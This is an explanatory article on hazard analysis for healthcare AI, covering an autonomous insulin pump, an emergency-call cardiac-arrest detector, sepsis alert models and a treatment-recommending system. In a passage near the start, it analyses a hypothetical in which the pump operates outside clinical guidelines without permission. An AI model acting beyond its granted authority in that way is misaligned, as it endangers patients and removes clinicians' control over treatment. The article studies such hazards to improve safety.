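The *Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach* (SHERPA) resembles an FMEA confined to human actions. Analysts and experienced staff break a job into small tasks, then look for ways someone could get each one wrong, such as skipping it or doing it to the wrong object. They also look for conditions that make these errors more likely, such as similar syringes lying side by side, and try to change those conditions.

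The third method was a *bow-tie analysis*, which the project carried out with the Safety Modelling, Assurance and Reporting Toolset (SMART) from NHS Digital, which also managed the health service's two clinical risk management standards, DCB 0129 and DCB 0160. A bow-tie diagram has a hazard at its centre. The causes are on the left, with the barriers that should stop them from producing the hazard, and the possible consequences are on the right, with the barriers that should limit them. If the hazard were too much insulin, a maximum infusion rate would be a barrier on the left and a low-blood-sugar alarm would be a barrier on the right. Analysts also record what could weaken each barrier, such as a nurse having already silenced the alarm several times.

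University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, guidance based on the project, gives a typical finding for each method.

| Method | Typical finding | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| FRAM | Written prescriptions are rarely complete, although official guidance says they should be | Rare events with severe consequences |
| SHERPA | Someone prints a label and puts it on the wrong syringe | Technical faults, such as a network failure that cuts the pump off from hospital records |
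| SMART | The pump works outside clinical guidelines as if it had permission, when nobody has given it | Everyday trade-offs and the psychology of errors |

The syringe label is a plain component failure, and an FMEA team would probably have found it too.

The case in which the pump acts without permission is harder to classify. If its software ignored a clear refusal, the software failed. But the guidance also mentions a software update that cancels a request for the pump to work outside the guidelines. Suppose that a doctor had already approved such a request, and that the update cleared the approval from the hospital's records without notifying the pump. The pump would keep operating under an approval that no longer existed, even if both programs met their specifications. An STPA analyst would call this a flaw in the pump's process model. SAM did not use STPA, although the method seems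 well suited to a device whose main risk is giving the wrong command.

Incomplete prescriptions are also failures in the narrow sense, and the FRAM analysts wanted to know why they were so common and so seldom caused trouble. Furniss and colleagues explain that a doctor might write only "fluids", or leave out a rate. A nurse who thinks the missing detail matters will challenge the doctor. Otherwise the nurse will most likely go ahead and fill in the detail later. The decision depends on how potent and urgent the drug is, and on whether the doctor is at the next bed or elsewhere in the hospital. This works because the nurse and the doctor usually have the same understanding of what is wrong with the patient, so an order that doesn't fit makes one of them uneasy.

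### Where the unit's work varied

Furniss and colleagues gathered most of their material in roughly monthly meetings and workshops between September 2018 and May 2019. Two analysts experienced in FRAM led the work with clinicians from nursing, pharmacy and anaesthesia. The clinicians demonstrated the pumps and computer systems to the others, and the team walked through the process twice. One analyst also drew on an earlier study of infusions in English hospitals.

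The resulting model has 38 functions, some of which varied little. The unit bought many high-risk drugs ready-made, which removed most of the variation in preparing them, and a nurse with one patient was unlikely to confuse that patient with another. Most of the variation was in ordering, administering and double-checking drugs.

The team traced this variation to what it calls contradictions, demands that staff could not fully satisfy together. For example, a nurse might have to give every prescribed drug to a patient with too few intravenous lines, when some of the drugs could not safely share a line. Nurses gave critical drugs first, fitted in short infusions, or ran a drug faster than usual after considering the effect. They sometimes used an access site that showed early signs of infection because they judged that delaying an urgent drug would be worse.

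Policy required a second nurse to check an infusion before it started, which conflicted with the expectation that nurses stay with their own patients. Some checks were therefore thorough and independent, some were quick confirmations by two nurses together, some took place after the infusion had started, and some never happened. Nurses tended to check more fully when the drug was unfamiliar or a colleague was stressed, and either nurse could ask for a fuller check.

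Furniss and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether this variation was good or bad, and they excluded the usual failure modes because they thought these would draw attention back to finding and fixing errors. This helped them see that a quick check frees a nurse for another patient, but it also means a hospital cannot use the analysis to identify which quick checks are dangerous. The paper does not report how many checks were skipped or how many infections came from doubtful access sites, so the claim that "this usually works" rests on the staff's judgement.

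### When the order comes after the drug

The most useful hazard in the project begins with a paperwork problem. Ideally, a doctor writes an order before a nurse gives a drug. In an emergency, the doctor may be putting a tube into a large vein and give the order aloud instead. If the drug is high-risk, two nurses should hear the order. The nurse gives the drug and makes a note, and the doctor writes the order afterwards. This avoids delaying treatment, but the nurse then has to make sure the doctor writes the order.

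If an infusion was about to run out and the doctor was unavailable to reorder it, nurses sometimes continued it, expecting an order to follow.

In a hypothetical case, a patient depends on a drug that maintains blood pressure. The syringe will be empty in 10 minutes, and the order needs renewing. The only doctor who can renew it is at an emergency on another ward and will be away for 25 minutes. Under current practice, the nurse starts the next syringe and gets the signature later. If the new pump will not start without an electronic order, the patient goes 15 minutes without the drug.

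The hazard in this case arises when everyone and everything meets the specification. The pump correctly found no order, the nurse followed the pump, and the doctor went where the need seemed greatest. According to Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, the unit's protocol required a prescription before any drug. The present, safer outcome therefore involves a component failure in the narrow sense, because staff give the drug without a prescription.

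Testing the pump would not reveal the problem, because a tester who tried to start an infusion without an order would record the refusal as a pass. A conventional error analysis could make matters worse if the team listed "drug given without prescription" as an error and chose the pump's refusal as the remedy. Furniss and colleagues warn that a naive design of this kind "could be disastrous in urgent cases".

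Hospitals have encountered part of this problem with real pumps. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* describes pumps that receive their settings from electronic orders and notes that staff still need to enter settings by hand during cardiac arrests, trauma and computer downtime. Those pumps also show the settings to a clinician for acceptance, a step the SAM pump would omit.

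Sujan and colleagues (2020) propose a pump that requires an electronic order but has a manual override. After an override, the system would remind the doctor to complete the order, so nurses would have to do less of this themselves. This is a sensible design, but the override needs analysis too. Nurses can mishear spoken orders, and electronic orders let software check for allergies and conflicting drugs. If nurses began using the override for convenience, the hospital would lose much of this protection. The hospital would have to decide which drugs a nurse may start this way, and for how long.

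### What a nurse learns by adjusting a pump

One nurse told the interviewers that an autonomous pump would save only seconds, because nurses adjust pumps while assessing the patient anyway. During those seconds the nurse also looks at the patient, talks to the family and notices things that aren't measured. The same nurse said you can sometimes tell just by looking at somebody that the day will end badly.

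Human factors researchers call this *situation awareness*, an up-to-date understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In FRAM terms, adjusting the pump has more than one output. One is the new insulin rate, which is in the protocol and which a machine can produce. Another is the nurse's fresh look at the patient, but a designer who works from the protocol will not know that anything depends on it.

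The loss would matter most when a nurse had to step in. A member of the hospital's education staff described a patient whose insulin was already at the top of its planned range, 4 ml an hour, and whose blood sugar was still very high after 15 minutes. The pump could raise the rate to 6, 8 or 12 ml an hour, or it could call someone. Calling early would mean many needless alarms, but if the pump waits, a nurse who has had little reason to think about the insulin for hours must work out quickly what has gone wrong.

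Alarms are already a weak way to get a nurse's attention. Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, cite a study that found 45.5 alarms per patient per hour in intensive care. Infusion pumps produced 9.6% of them, and only 7.6% of the pump alarms signalled a real problem. That works out at

45.5 × 0.096 ≈ 4.4

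pump alarms an hour for each patient, of which about 0.33 are real, or one every three hours. A call for help from an autonomous pump would have to stand out from the other twelve or so.

The SAM team proposed that the pump predict when it would lose control of the blood sugar, then hand over to the nurse with a history of what it had done and a forecast. The nurse would learn a good deal about the insulin but nothing about how the patient looked.

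The pump can also lack information about the patient. Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2019) point out in *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence* that the AI cannot account for care that is missing from the record. For example, a patient who is being fed through a tube may start vomiting. The nurse stops the feed, cleans up and settles the patient, and records the change 20 minutes later. Until then, the pump keeps giving insulin as if the patient were still being fed. Its sensor will eventually detect the falling blood sugar, but the insulin already given will keep working. When nurses controlled both the feed and the insulin, the nurse who stopped the feed could turn down the insulin at the same time.

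This hazard also interacts with the override. Letting nurses give urgent drugs before the order is written protects the patient from delay, but it makes the record less complete just when treatment is changing fastest. Analysts would have to study the two designs together.

How much awareness nurses would lose is uncertain. A nurse with one autonomous insulin pump would still have to visit the patient's other infusions, so the first such pump might make little difference. The effect would presumably grow as more pumps adjusted themselves. Evidence from aviation somewhat supports the worry. Sujan and colleagues describe a 2014 simulator study of 16 airline pilots, whose manual control skills were mostly intact even when they seldom practised them. The pilots had more trouble with the mental work of flying without automation, such as keeping track of their position. How much trouble they had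 seemed to depend on how actively they supervised the automation.

There is little direct evidence from healthcare. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that researchers seldom raised the loss of skills or of involvement in the work, and had not systematically tested either in prospective studies of clinicians. The expert panel convened by Mamdani and colleagues proposed remote monitoring that would spare clinicians frequent bedside checks. The panel counted this as a saving, but the Derby nurse described those checks as part of the assessment.

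### Which of these hazards anyone has seen

The project's findings about present work are much firmer than its findings about the pump.

| Reported in current work | Inferred for the future pump |
|---|---|
| Nurses sometimes give a drug before the written order | A pump that demands an order delays an urgent drug |
| Nurses assess the patient while they adjust pumps | Nurses notice a problem later once pumps adjust themselves |
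| Doctors and nurses complete some records afterwards | The pump acts on a record that is out of date |
| No counterpart | The pump works outside guidelines without permission |

Even the left-hand column mostly records what clinicians said about their work, which can differ from what they do. Everyone who wrote the FRAM paper was both an investigator and a participant, and the nurse on the team was the clinician most closely involved. Furniss and colleagues acknowledge that they could have consulted more people and studied only one unit. Work would vary differently in a hospital that mixed more of its own drugs or already used electronic prescriptions.

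The four inferences in the right-hand column remain untested. Mamdani's panel knew of no smart pump that used an AI algorithm as of 2026. It also noted that only 9% to 15% of US hospitals had connected their pumps to electronic records as of 2021, so many hospitals would have lacked the data that an autonomous pump needs. The inference about electronic orders is the strongest of the four, because a refusal to start follows from the design and staff have described situations in which it would cause harm. The inference about awareness depends on how people would adapt, and they might find new reasons to visit the bedside.

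The comparison of methods deserves even more caution because, according to the University of York, no such comparison can avoid confounding. Different analysts notice different things, and one analyst who applies several methods in turn learns about the system along the way. An expert may also mention something important that is unrelated to the method in use.

Both the FRAM paper and the 2020 paper by Sujan and colleagues report that nurses give drugs before a prescription is written. The 2020 analysis used SHERPA and interviews with ten more clinicians, though the two teams overlapped and worked with the same unit. FRAM gives analysts a better reason to ask what the late prescription achieves, but the project cannot show that they would have missed the practice without it. Having an intensive care nurse at the workshops may have mattered more than the choice of method.

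### A robot assistant for wound care

A more recent study relied less on what staff could recall. Stabenow, Jurosch and colleagues (2026), in *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems*, used FRAM to work out how a future robot should help nurses and doctors change dressings after surgery. They observed 28 dressing changes after gallbladder or hernia operations at a university hospital in Munich.

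Changing a dressing is easier with an assistant, who opens sterile packages and hands over the contents so that the person treating the wound does not contaminate them. The researchers fitted the dressing trolley with a scanner and recorded each package as it was used. An observer also pressed a key to log events such as a request, a handover or a wait. They then built the FRAM model from these records and interviewed a medical student, a senior physician and a hygiene expert about it.

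Good assistants said very little. The person treating the wound talked to the patient almost constantly and seldom gave the assistant explicit instructions. An assistant who knew the procedure would prepare the next items, stand nearby for a moment and hand them over without a word. The written steps for changing a dressing cover hand disinfection and waste disposal but don't describe this silent coordination.

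The robot should therefore prepare items that go together, respond to movement as well as speech, and signal that it is ready without interrupting. The interviewees liked the idea of a robot that offered advice, but worried that a patient who heard it correct a doctor might lose confidence if the doctor ignored it. The robot should therefore make suggestions instead of corrections. The hygiene expert proposed going through the necessary items before anyone approached the bed.

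These requirements have a better observational basis than the warnings about the pump, because the researchers recorded what assistants did and when. But they come from observing two kinds of surgery on one ward, and nobody has tried the robot at a bedside. The study also did not analyze hazards. It shows that a robot should have the next dressing open before anyone asks for it, but does not examine what happens when the wound looks worse than expected and the open dressing is the wrong one.

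## AI that listens for cardiac arrest in emergency calls

The autonomous infusion pump never treated a patient, so nobody could compare its predicted hazards with what happened in use. Copenhagen's ambulance service ran an AI system on live emergency calls and tested it in a randomised trial. The system detected more cardiac arrests than the staff did, but staff who saw its alerts did not clearly recognise more of them than staff who did not.

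### Recognising a cardiac arrest by telephone

When someone's heart stops outside hospital, a bystander has to make the emergency call. The dispatcher must work out what has happened from the caller's description, send an ambulance and explain how to give chest compressions (CPR). Sujan, Thimbleby and Habli (2022), in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, estimate that about 60,000 people a year in the United Kingdom have a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Each minute of delay before a defibrillator shock lowers the probability of survival by 10%. Dispatchers miss around a quarter of arrests, partly because the signs can be subtle. For example, a patient may go on gasping after the heart has stopped, and the caller may report this as breathing.

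The Danish company Corti developed software that estimates the probability of a cardiac arrest every second, based on everything the caller and dispatcher have said so far. If the estimate passes a threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) note in *To explain or not to explain?* that the alert gives neither a reason nor a level of confidence.

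*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) first compared the model with dispatchers on past calls. The accuracy figures below for those calls come from a summary, *Machine learning to recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls* (2019). The live figures come from the later trial, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021).

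| | Dispatchers, past calls | Model, past calls | Dispatchers, live calls | Model, live calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of arrests detected (sensitivity) | 72.5% | 84.1% | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Share of other calls correctly left alone (specificity) | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 33.0% | 20.9% | 55.8% | 17.8% |

*Machine learning tool to recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls* reports that the model was also faster on past calls, with a median of 44 seconds against 54. Its accuracy barely changed on live calls, so the problem in the trial was not the common one of a model that works only on old data.

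The last row looks odd beside a specificity of 97.4%, but it follows from how rare arrests are. They made up 1,110 of the 169,049 live calls that the model processed, or about 657 in every 100,000. The model detects 85% of those, which is 558. It also flags 2.6% of the other 99,343 calls, which is 2,583. The share of alerts that are real is therefore

558 / (558 + 2,583) ≈ 17.8%.

A dispatcher who saw every alert would find that more than four in five were false.

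Results from other services were weaker. *Detecting Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Using Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA) and Corti, describes pilots in France and Italy in 2018 and 2019. The model detected 3.9 percentage points more arrests than call-takers in Italy, and in France it reduced undetected arrests by 5.5 points. Corti had 81 hours of French training data and 95 hours of Italian, compared with 7,211 hours of Danish. About half the calls in the French test set were cardiac arrests, so the test could not show how false alerts would outnumber correct ones in ordinary work, where arrests are rarer.

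These accuracy figures are out of date, because speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2019. The trial is still worth studying for what happened after people received the alerts.

### The Copenhagen trial

The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a computer program randomly showed or suppressed the alert, so the same dispatchers handled flagged calls with and without alerts.

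The service received 226,130 calls in that time, but the model processed only three-quarters of them because the servers were too small for the load. It flagged 5,847 calls, of which the researchers randomised 5,242. They then excluded 4,588, mostly because no arrest had occurred, but also for reasons such as the caller having already started CPR or having rung before about the same patient. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

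| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert suppressed (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Mean time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Recognition was 2.6 percentage points higher with the alerts (P = 0.15). An approximate 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts, runs from 1.6 points lower to 6.8 points higher. This range includes a worthwhile benefit, so the trial does not show that the alerts were ineffective.

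The design also made a benefit hard to find. Blomberg's team had planned for a difference of ten percentage points, the gap between the model and dispatchers in the earlier study. But dispatchers in the trial recognised 90.5% of arrests without seeing an alert, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. This rate was high because the trial included only calls that the model had flagged, and arrests that the model detects easily are often obvious to dispatchers too.

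### Why an accurate model changed so little

How much a service gains from alerts depends on three quantities:

gain = (share of arrests the model flags) × (share of those that dispatchers would otherwise miss) × (share of those misses that an alert prevents).

The trial gives rough values for each. The model flagged 85% of arrests, dispatchers without alerts missed 9.5% of the flagged ones, and the alerts seem to have prevented 2.6 / 9.5, or about 27%, of those misses. The gain is then

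0.85 × 0.095 × 0.27 ≈ 0.022,

or about two more arrests recognised in every hundred. The 27% is very uncertain, and the 85% comes from a broader set of calls than the other two figures. Still, the arithmetic shows where the improvement was lost. If the model had flagged 95% of arrests and nothing else had changed, the gain would have risen only to 2.4 in a hundred. If dispatchers had acted on every correct alert, it would have been about eight. (A better model would probably also flag harder calls, which dispatchers miss more often, so the first figure may be too low.)

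A test of the model measures only the first quantity, and the third depends on the dispatchers. When dispatchers saw an alert, they recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, on average. In the other group, they recognised it 22 seconds after the suppressed alert would have appeared. Most dispatchers who saw alerts therefore seem to have recognised the arrest in their usual way and at their usual speed.

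It is less clear why they did so because, as Sujan and colleagues point out, the trial measured outcomes and did not investigate reasons. Amann and colleagues, whose co-authors include two of the trial's researchers, suggest that dispatchers did not trust the system. Its alerts were usually wrong, and without an explanation dispatchers could not easily tell which ones were right. The trial's researchers also regretted not giving dispatchers more training.

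Ignoring alerts may have been partly reasonable. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if staff had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent ambulances with lights and sirens 1,519 more times, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra dispatches for each extra arrest recognised. Many ambulance services might accept that trade-off, but a dispatcher who gets one false alert after another does not see it in those terms.

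Another possibility is that the system helped in both groups. MedPath's *machine learning cardiac arrest recognition*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists as one aim finding out whether any gain came from the alerts or from dispatchers concentrating harder on cardiac arrest once the machine was there. The trial could not separate the two, because every dispatcher saw some alerts and could carry what they learned into calls without one. Dispatchers detected 77.5% of arrests during the trial, against 72.5% in the earlier study. That rise fits this explanation, but other changes in staff, training or callers between the two periods could also explain it.

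### The Welsh safety case

The Welsh Ambulance Service, which covers about three million people, considered adopting Corti's system and wanted to examine its safety first. In the resulting project, ASSIST, researchers planned to interview 15 to 20 people, from call operators to IT staff, about how the AI might change their work, what training they would need and how to investigate incidents. They also planned to write a *clinical safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Three of the plan's co-authors worked for Corti.

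The plan for the safety case began with a "hazard analysis and risk assessment" under the same two NHS standards that the infusion pump project had drawn on. The team would turn the results into safety requirements, first for the call centre as a whole and then for the software and its screen. Finally, they would test the system in a simulated call centre, measuring time to recognition, time to action and the operators' workload. The protocol does not mention FRAM, and ASSIST should not be counted as an application of it, even though Mark Sujan had worked on the pump project, which did use it.

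Little of this went as planned, and negotiations over data took up most of the two years, according to *Information governance as a socio-technical process* (Rees, Holding and Sujan, 2023). Corti needed recordings of calls from Wales because the system had previously been tested in densely populated areas, whereas much of Wales is rural and some callers speak Welsh. But a voice can identify a person even after their name is removed. Asking callers for consent could have distressed people who had just watched a relative collapse, and the rule that lets the health service share data for a patient's own care did not seem to cover safety testing.

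One proposed solution was to run the software on the ambulance service's computers. Rees and colleagues noticed that this might also shift responsibility for proving the system safe from the developer to the service, although neither had done such work before. A hazard analysis of the whole service needs data and knowledge that no single organisation holds, so somebody must have the authority to bring them together.

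According to the University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)*, the team finished the interviews, used them to set safety requirements and started the safety case. Neither that page, the protocol nor the account by Rees and colleagues lists the hazards or reports what the staff said. Sujan returned to the project in a 2023 book chapter, which used the infusion pump as its other example. Patient Safety Learning's *Looking at the Safety of AI from a Systems Perspective* (2023) summarises the chapter's argument as a call for a systems approach to designing healthcare AI from the outset.

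### How an arrest could still go unrecognised

An analyst without the Welsh team's list could still work out a good deal from the trial and the descriptions of the system. The main hazard is that a caller gets no CPR instructions while the patient is in cardiac arrest. A second hazard is that no ambulance is free for someone who urgently needs one. The table lists ways the caller, dispatcher, protocol and alert could interact to cause either hazard.

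| What happens | Does a component have to fail? | What the trial adds |
|---|---|---|
| The alert comes after the dispatcher has settled on another explanation | No, unless a specification limits the delay | Alerts came before recognition on average, but their timing varied widely |
| The dispatcher disregards a correct alert | Depends on the protocol | Dispatchers missed 22 of 318 arrests despite an alert |
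| The alert distracts the dispatcher from the caller | No | No average delay on real arrests; nothing on false alerts |
| The alert changes which questions the dispatcher asks | No | Nothing |
| The dispatcher takes the lack of an alert as reassurance | No, if the model's miss rate is one the service accepted | Nothing |
| Dispatchers obey false alerts and tie up ambulances | No | An estimate of extra dispatches, but not of their effect on other patients |
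| The model copes badly with the caller's language or accent | Depends on what the specification covers | Nothing about Wales |
| The servers go down | Yes | The model did not process a quarter of calls |

It is hard to tell whether disregarding an alert counts as a failure, because two accounts differ on what dispatchers had to do. Blomberg and colleagues write that dispatchers could ignore the alert. Amann and colleagues write that the protocol required dispatchers to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing before they could dismiss it. A dispatcher who ignored a correct alert without asking again did nothing wrong under the first account, but departed from procedure under the second, which is a component failure.

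The trial is mildly reassuring about distraction, since dispatchers were no slower to recognise a real arrest with an alert on the screen. But the researchers left false alarms out of this comparison, and distraction seems most likely to matter in those calls. There were 2,122 false alarms in the group that saw alerts. Some of the patients in those calls may have had a stroke or severe bleeding, and a dispatcher who went back to questions about breathing could have lost time on the real problem.

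Changes in how dispatchers question callers could also affect the model. ILCOR (2024), the international committee on resuscitation, lists insufficient questioning, for example about breathing, among the reasons dispatchers miss arrests. Corti's software analyses what the dispatcher says as well as what the caller says. If dispatchers came to rely on the software and asked less about breathing, callers would say less about it, and the model would have less information for detecting an arrest. A FRAM analyst would draw this as a loop in which the alerts affect the questions and the questions affect the alerts. A test on recordings cannot reproduce this loop, because the dispatchers in the recordings asked their questions without the system.

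The trial was least able to detect false reassurance, in which dispatchers treat the lack of an alert as an all-clear. Suppose a model flags 850 of 1,000 arrests, and its alerts raise dispatchers' recognition of these from 90% to 93%, or about 26 more patients. Suppose also that false reassurance lowers their recognition of the other 150 from 40% to 20%, or 30 fewer patients. A trial confined to flagged calls would show a gain of three percentage points, even though the service recognised fewer arrests overall than before.

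These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that this happened in Copenhagen. Dispatchers there had little reason to find a blank screen reassuring, because the trial suppressed half the alerts and the servers were often down. In routine use, with reliable servers and every alert visible, they would have more reason to take a blank screen as a sign that the patient was not in cardiac arrest.

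### A missing benefit and a new danger

The trial found no sign that alerts harmed patients. Dispatchers recognized a slightly higher share of arrests with alerts, and the timings were almost identical. Dispatchers were missing arrests long before the software was installed, and the trial found that a model with better detection than theirs did not clearly reduce the problem.

The result points to a hazard only indirectly, through how a service might respond to the model's accuracy. Copenhagen's dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of extra training. A manager who expected the software to catch 85% of arrests might shorten that training or hire less experienced staff. If dispatchers still acted mainly on their own judgement, the service would have weakened the skill it depended on in exchange for a gain of perhaps two arrests in a hundred, and every component could still have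 met its specification.

How much such alerts can help is still uncertain. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings* (Miles, Brady and colleagues, 2026) reviews 236 publications from 2013 to 2024 and describes the use of AI in emergency care outside hospital as inconsistent and poorly understood. Amann and colleagues reported that the Copenhagen system was still in use in 2022, after the trial. Keeping it in use may be defensible, given a small possible benefit and no measured harm, but the decision rests more on the model's accuracy than on any demonstrated improvement in the service.

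Recognition is also only one step in the rescue. Hildebrandt (2026) reports in *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders* that dispatchers in Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, alerted nearby volunteers in only 57% of the cases that qualified. The region has since changed its system to make these alerts more consistent. A service that judged its AI by recognition alone could improve its recognition rate and still leave many patients without a volunteer who might have reached them before the ambulance.

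## Sepsis alerts and treatment advice in hospitals

Copenhagen's dispatchers could carry on much as before after an alert, but in some American hospitals a sepsis alert starts a treatment protocol that nurses have to follow. Hospitals have a medical reason to hurry. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But when nurses start the protocol quickly, they can also give it to a patient it does not suit.

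### A dialysis patient in Nevada

In March 2025, the Associated Press reported a case described by Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada. Euronews (2025) and Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* carried the story. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) gives the fullest account.

An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. While Hart was still listening to the ambulance report, the hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not coping, so a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told Hart to go ahead because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor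 overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. (The Associated Press story ends differently, with the doctor's intervention leading to a slow infusion of fluids.)

Everything known about the case comes from Hart. The hospital would not comment, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) notes that nobody has given a date for the case. None of these reports names the software.

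| Part of the system | What it did | Did it depart from its specification or procedure? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert software | Flagged a patient with very low blood pressure | Nothing suggests so |
| Protocol | Called for rapid fluids | It may have lacked an exception for dialysis patients |
| Charge nurse | Ordered fluids, then repeated the order | Only if the protocol had such an exception |
| Hart | Examined the patient and refused | Yes |
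| Doctor | Changed the treatment | No |

The only clear departure from procedure protected the patient. Intensive care nurses who gave urgent drugs before a written order also protected patients by departing from procedure.

A test of the alert software would not have revealed the danger. It is unclear from the reports whether the woman had sepsis. If she did, a tester would count the alert as a correct detection. Otherwise, the tester would count it as one of many false alarms, no different from one for a patient who could safely take the fluid.

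An STPA analyst would notice that the person with the best information lacked the authority to act on it. Hart had seen the catheter, but only a doctor could change the treatment. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes the same arrangement in California, where a cancer nurse was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because it did not account for the patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an override.

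In Henderson, a doctor got the information only by happening to be within earshot. A hospital could get such information to doctors reliably by requiring staff to check for dialysis before giving rapid fluids, and by letting a nurse pause the protocol while calling a doctor. The pause should apply only to fluids and only when the nurse has a specific concern, because pausing after every alert would delay treatment for patients who do have sepsis.

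### What validation found in the Epic sepsis model

Some sepsis alerts are inaccurate, and model evaluation is the right way to find that out. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, which means that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time, which is a different measure.

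At the usual alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to a summary of the earlier research by Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. In 1,000 hospital stays, about 70 patients would have sepsis and the model would flag 23 of them. The total number of patients flagged would be

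23 / 0.12 ≈ 192,

which agrees with MedCity News's figure of alerts for nearly a fifth of patients. Staff would have to look into 169 false alarms and would get no alert for 47 patients with sepsis.

Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three outside studies and got 0.65. A hospital that bought the model because of Epic's figures could reasonably call this a component failure, but part of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the 2021 study said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which are an imprecise guide to when sepsis begins.

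Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version did better at every site, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

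The comparison also revealed problems that a single accuracy figure would not show. One health system would have to set its alert threshold at a score of 14 out of 100 to catch 60% of cases, while another would have to set it at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Even with thresholds set correctly for each system, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

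The model also depends on the laboratory for blood counts. Epic advises against relying on its scores in the first hour unless a count is available. Between 10% and 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count, so Wong and colleagues left them out of the accuracy figures. A model can be accurate for the patients it assesses while a slow laboratory leaves others without a usable prediction, much as the Thai eye-screening system could be accurate on the photographs it accepted.

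Clinicians' reactions to alerts also make the model's accuracy harder to measure. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. The alerts could therefore have made the model look more accurate than it was. The rate of recorded sepsis did not change when hospitals switched versions, which is some evidence against this, but the old version had already been sending alerts.

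The 2026 study was not designed to measure whether the new version saved lives. Even a better model would have started the fluid protocol in Henderson if the patient had sepsis.

### Four dangerous treatments for the AI Clinician

A system that recommends treatment needs another kind of test, because a correct diagnosis can still lead to a dangerous dose. The AI Clinician is a research system that recommends hourly doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on past intensive care records, rewarding it when a patient was alive after 90 days and penalising it when the patient had died.

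Doctors do not agree on the ideal doses for sepsis, so Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, looked for decisions that would be dangerous whatever the best treatment might be. They used expert opinion and earlier studies to define four scenarios in which the dose was far too high or far too low, then counted how often clinicians and the AI made each decision in the same records.

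| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 54% of 29,089 occasions |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 54% of 661 |
| Normal blood pressure, high pressure in the central veins and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid | 37% of 9,409 |

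The AI made fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians in three of the scenarios, and the difference in the third row was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. Across all four scenarios, the original AI made about 6% fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians, and the retrained one made 12% fewer.

The comparison is probably unfair to the clinicians. Experienced staff left low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, and some of them presumably had a reason. Festor's team tried to exclude patients near the end of life but expected that some remained. They also note that a patient with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure. The records contain the dose but not the reason for it, so the AI can appear safer partly because it didn't have to handle the circumstances that led clinicians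 to depart from usual treatment.

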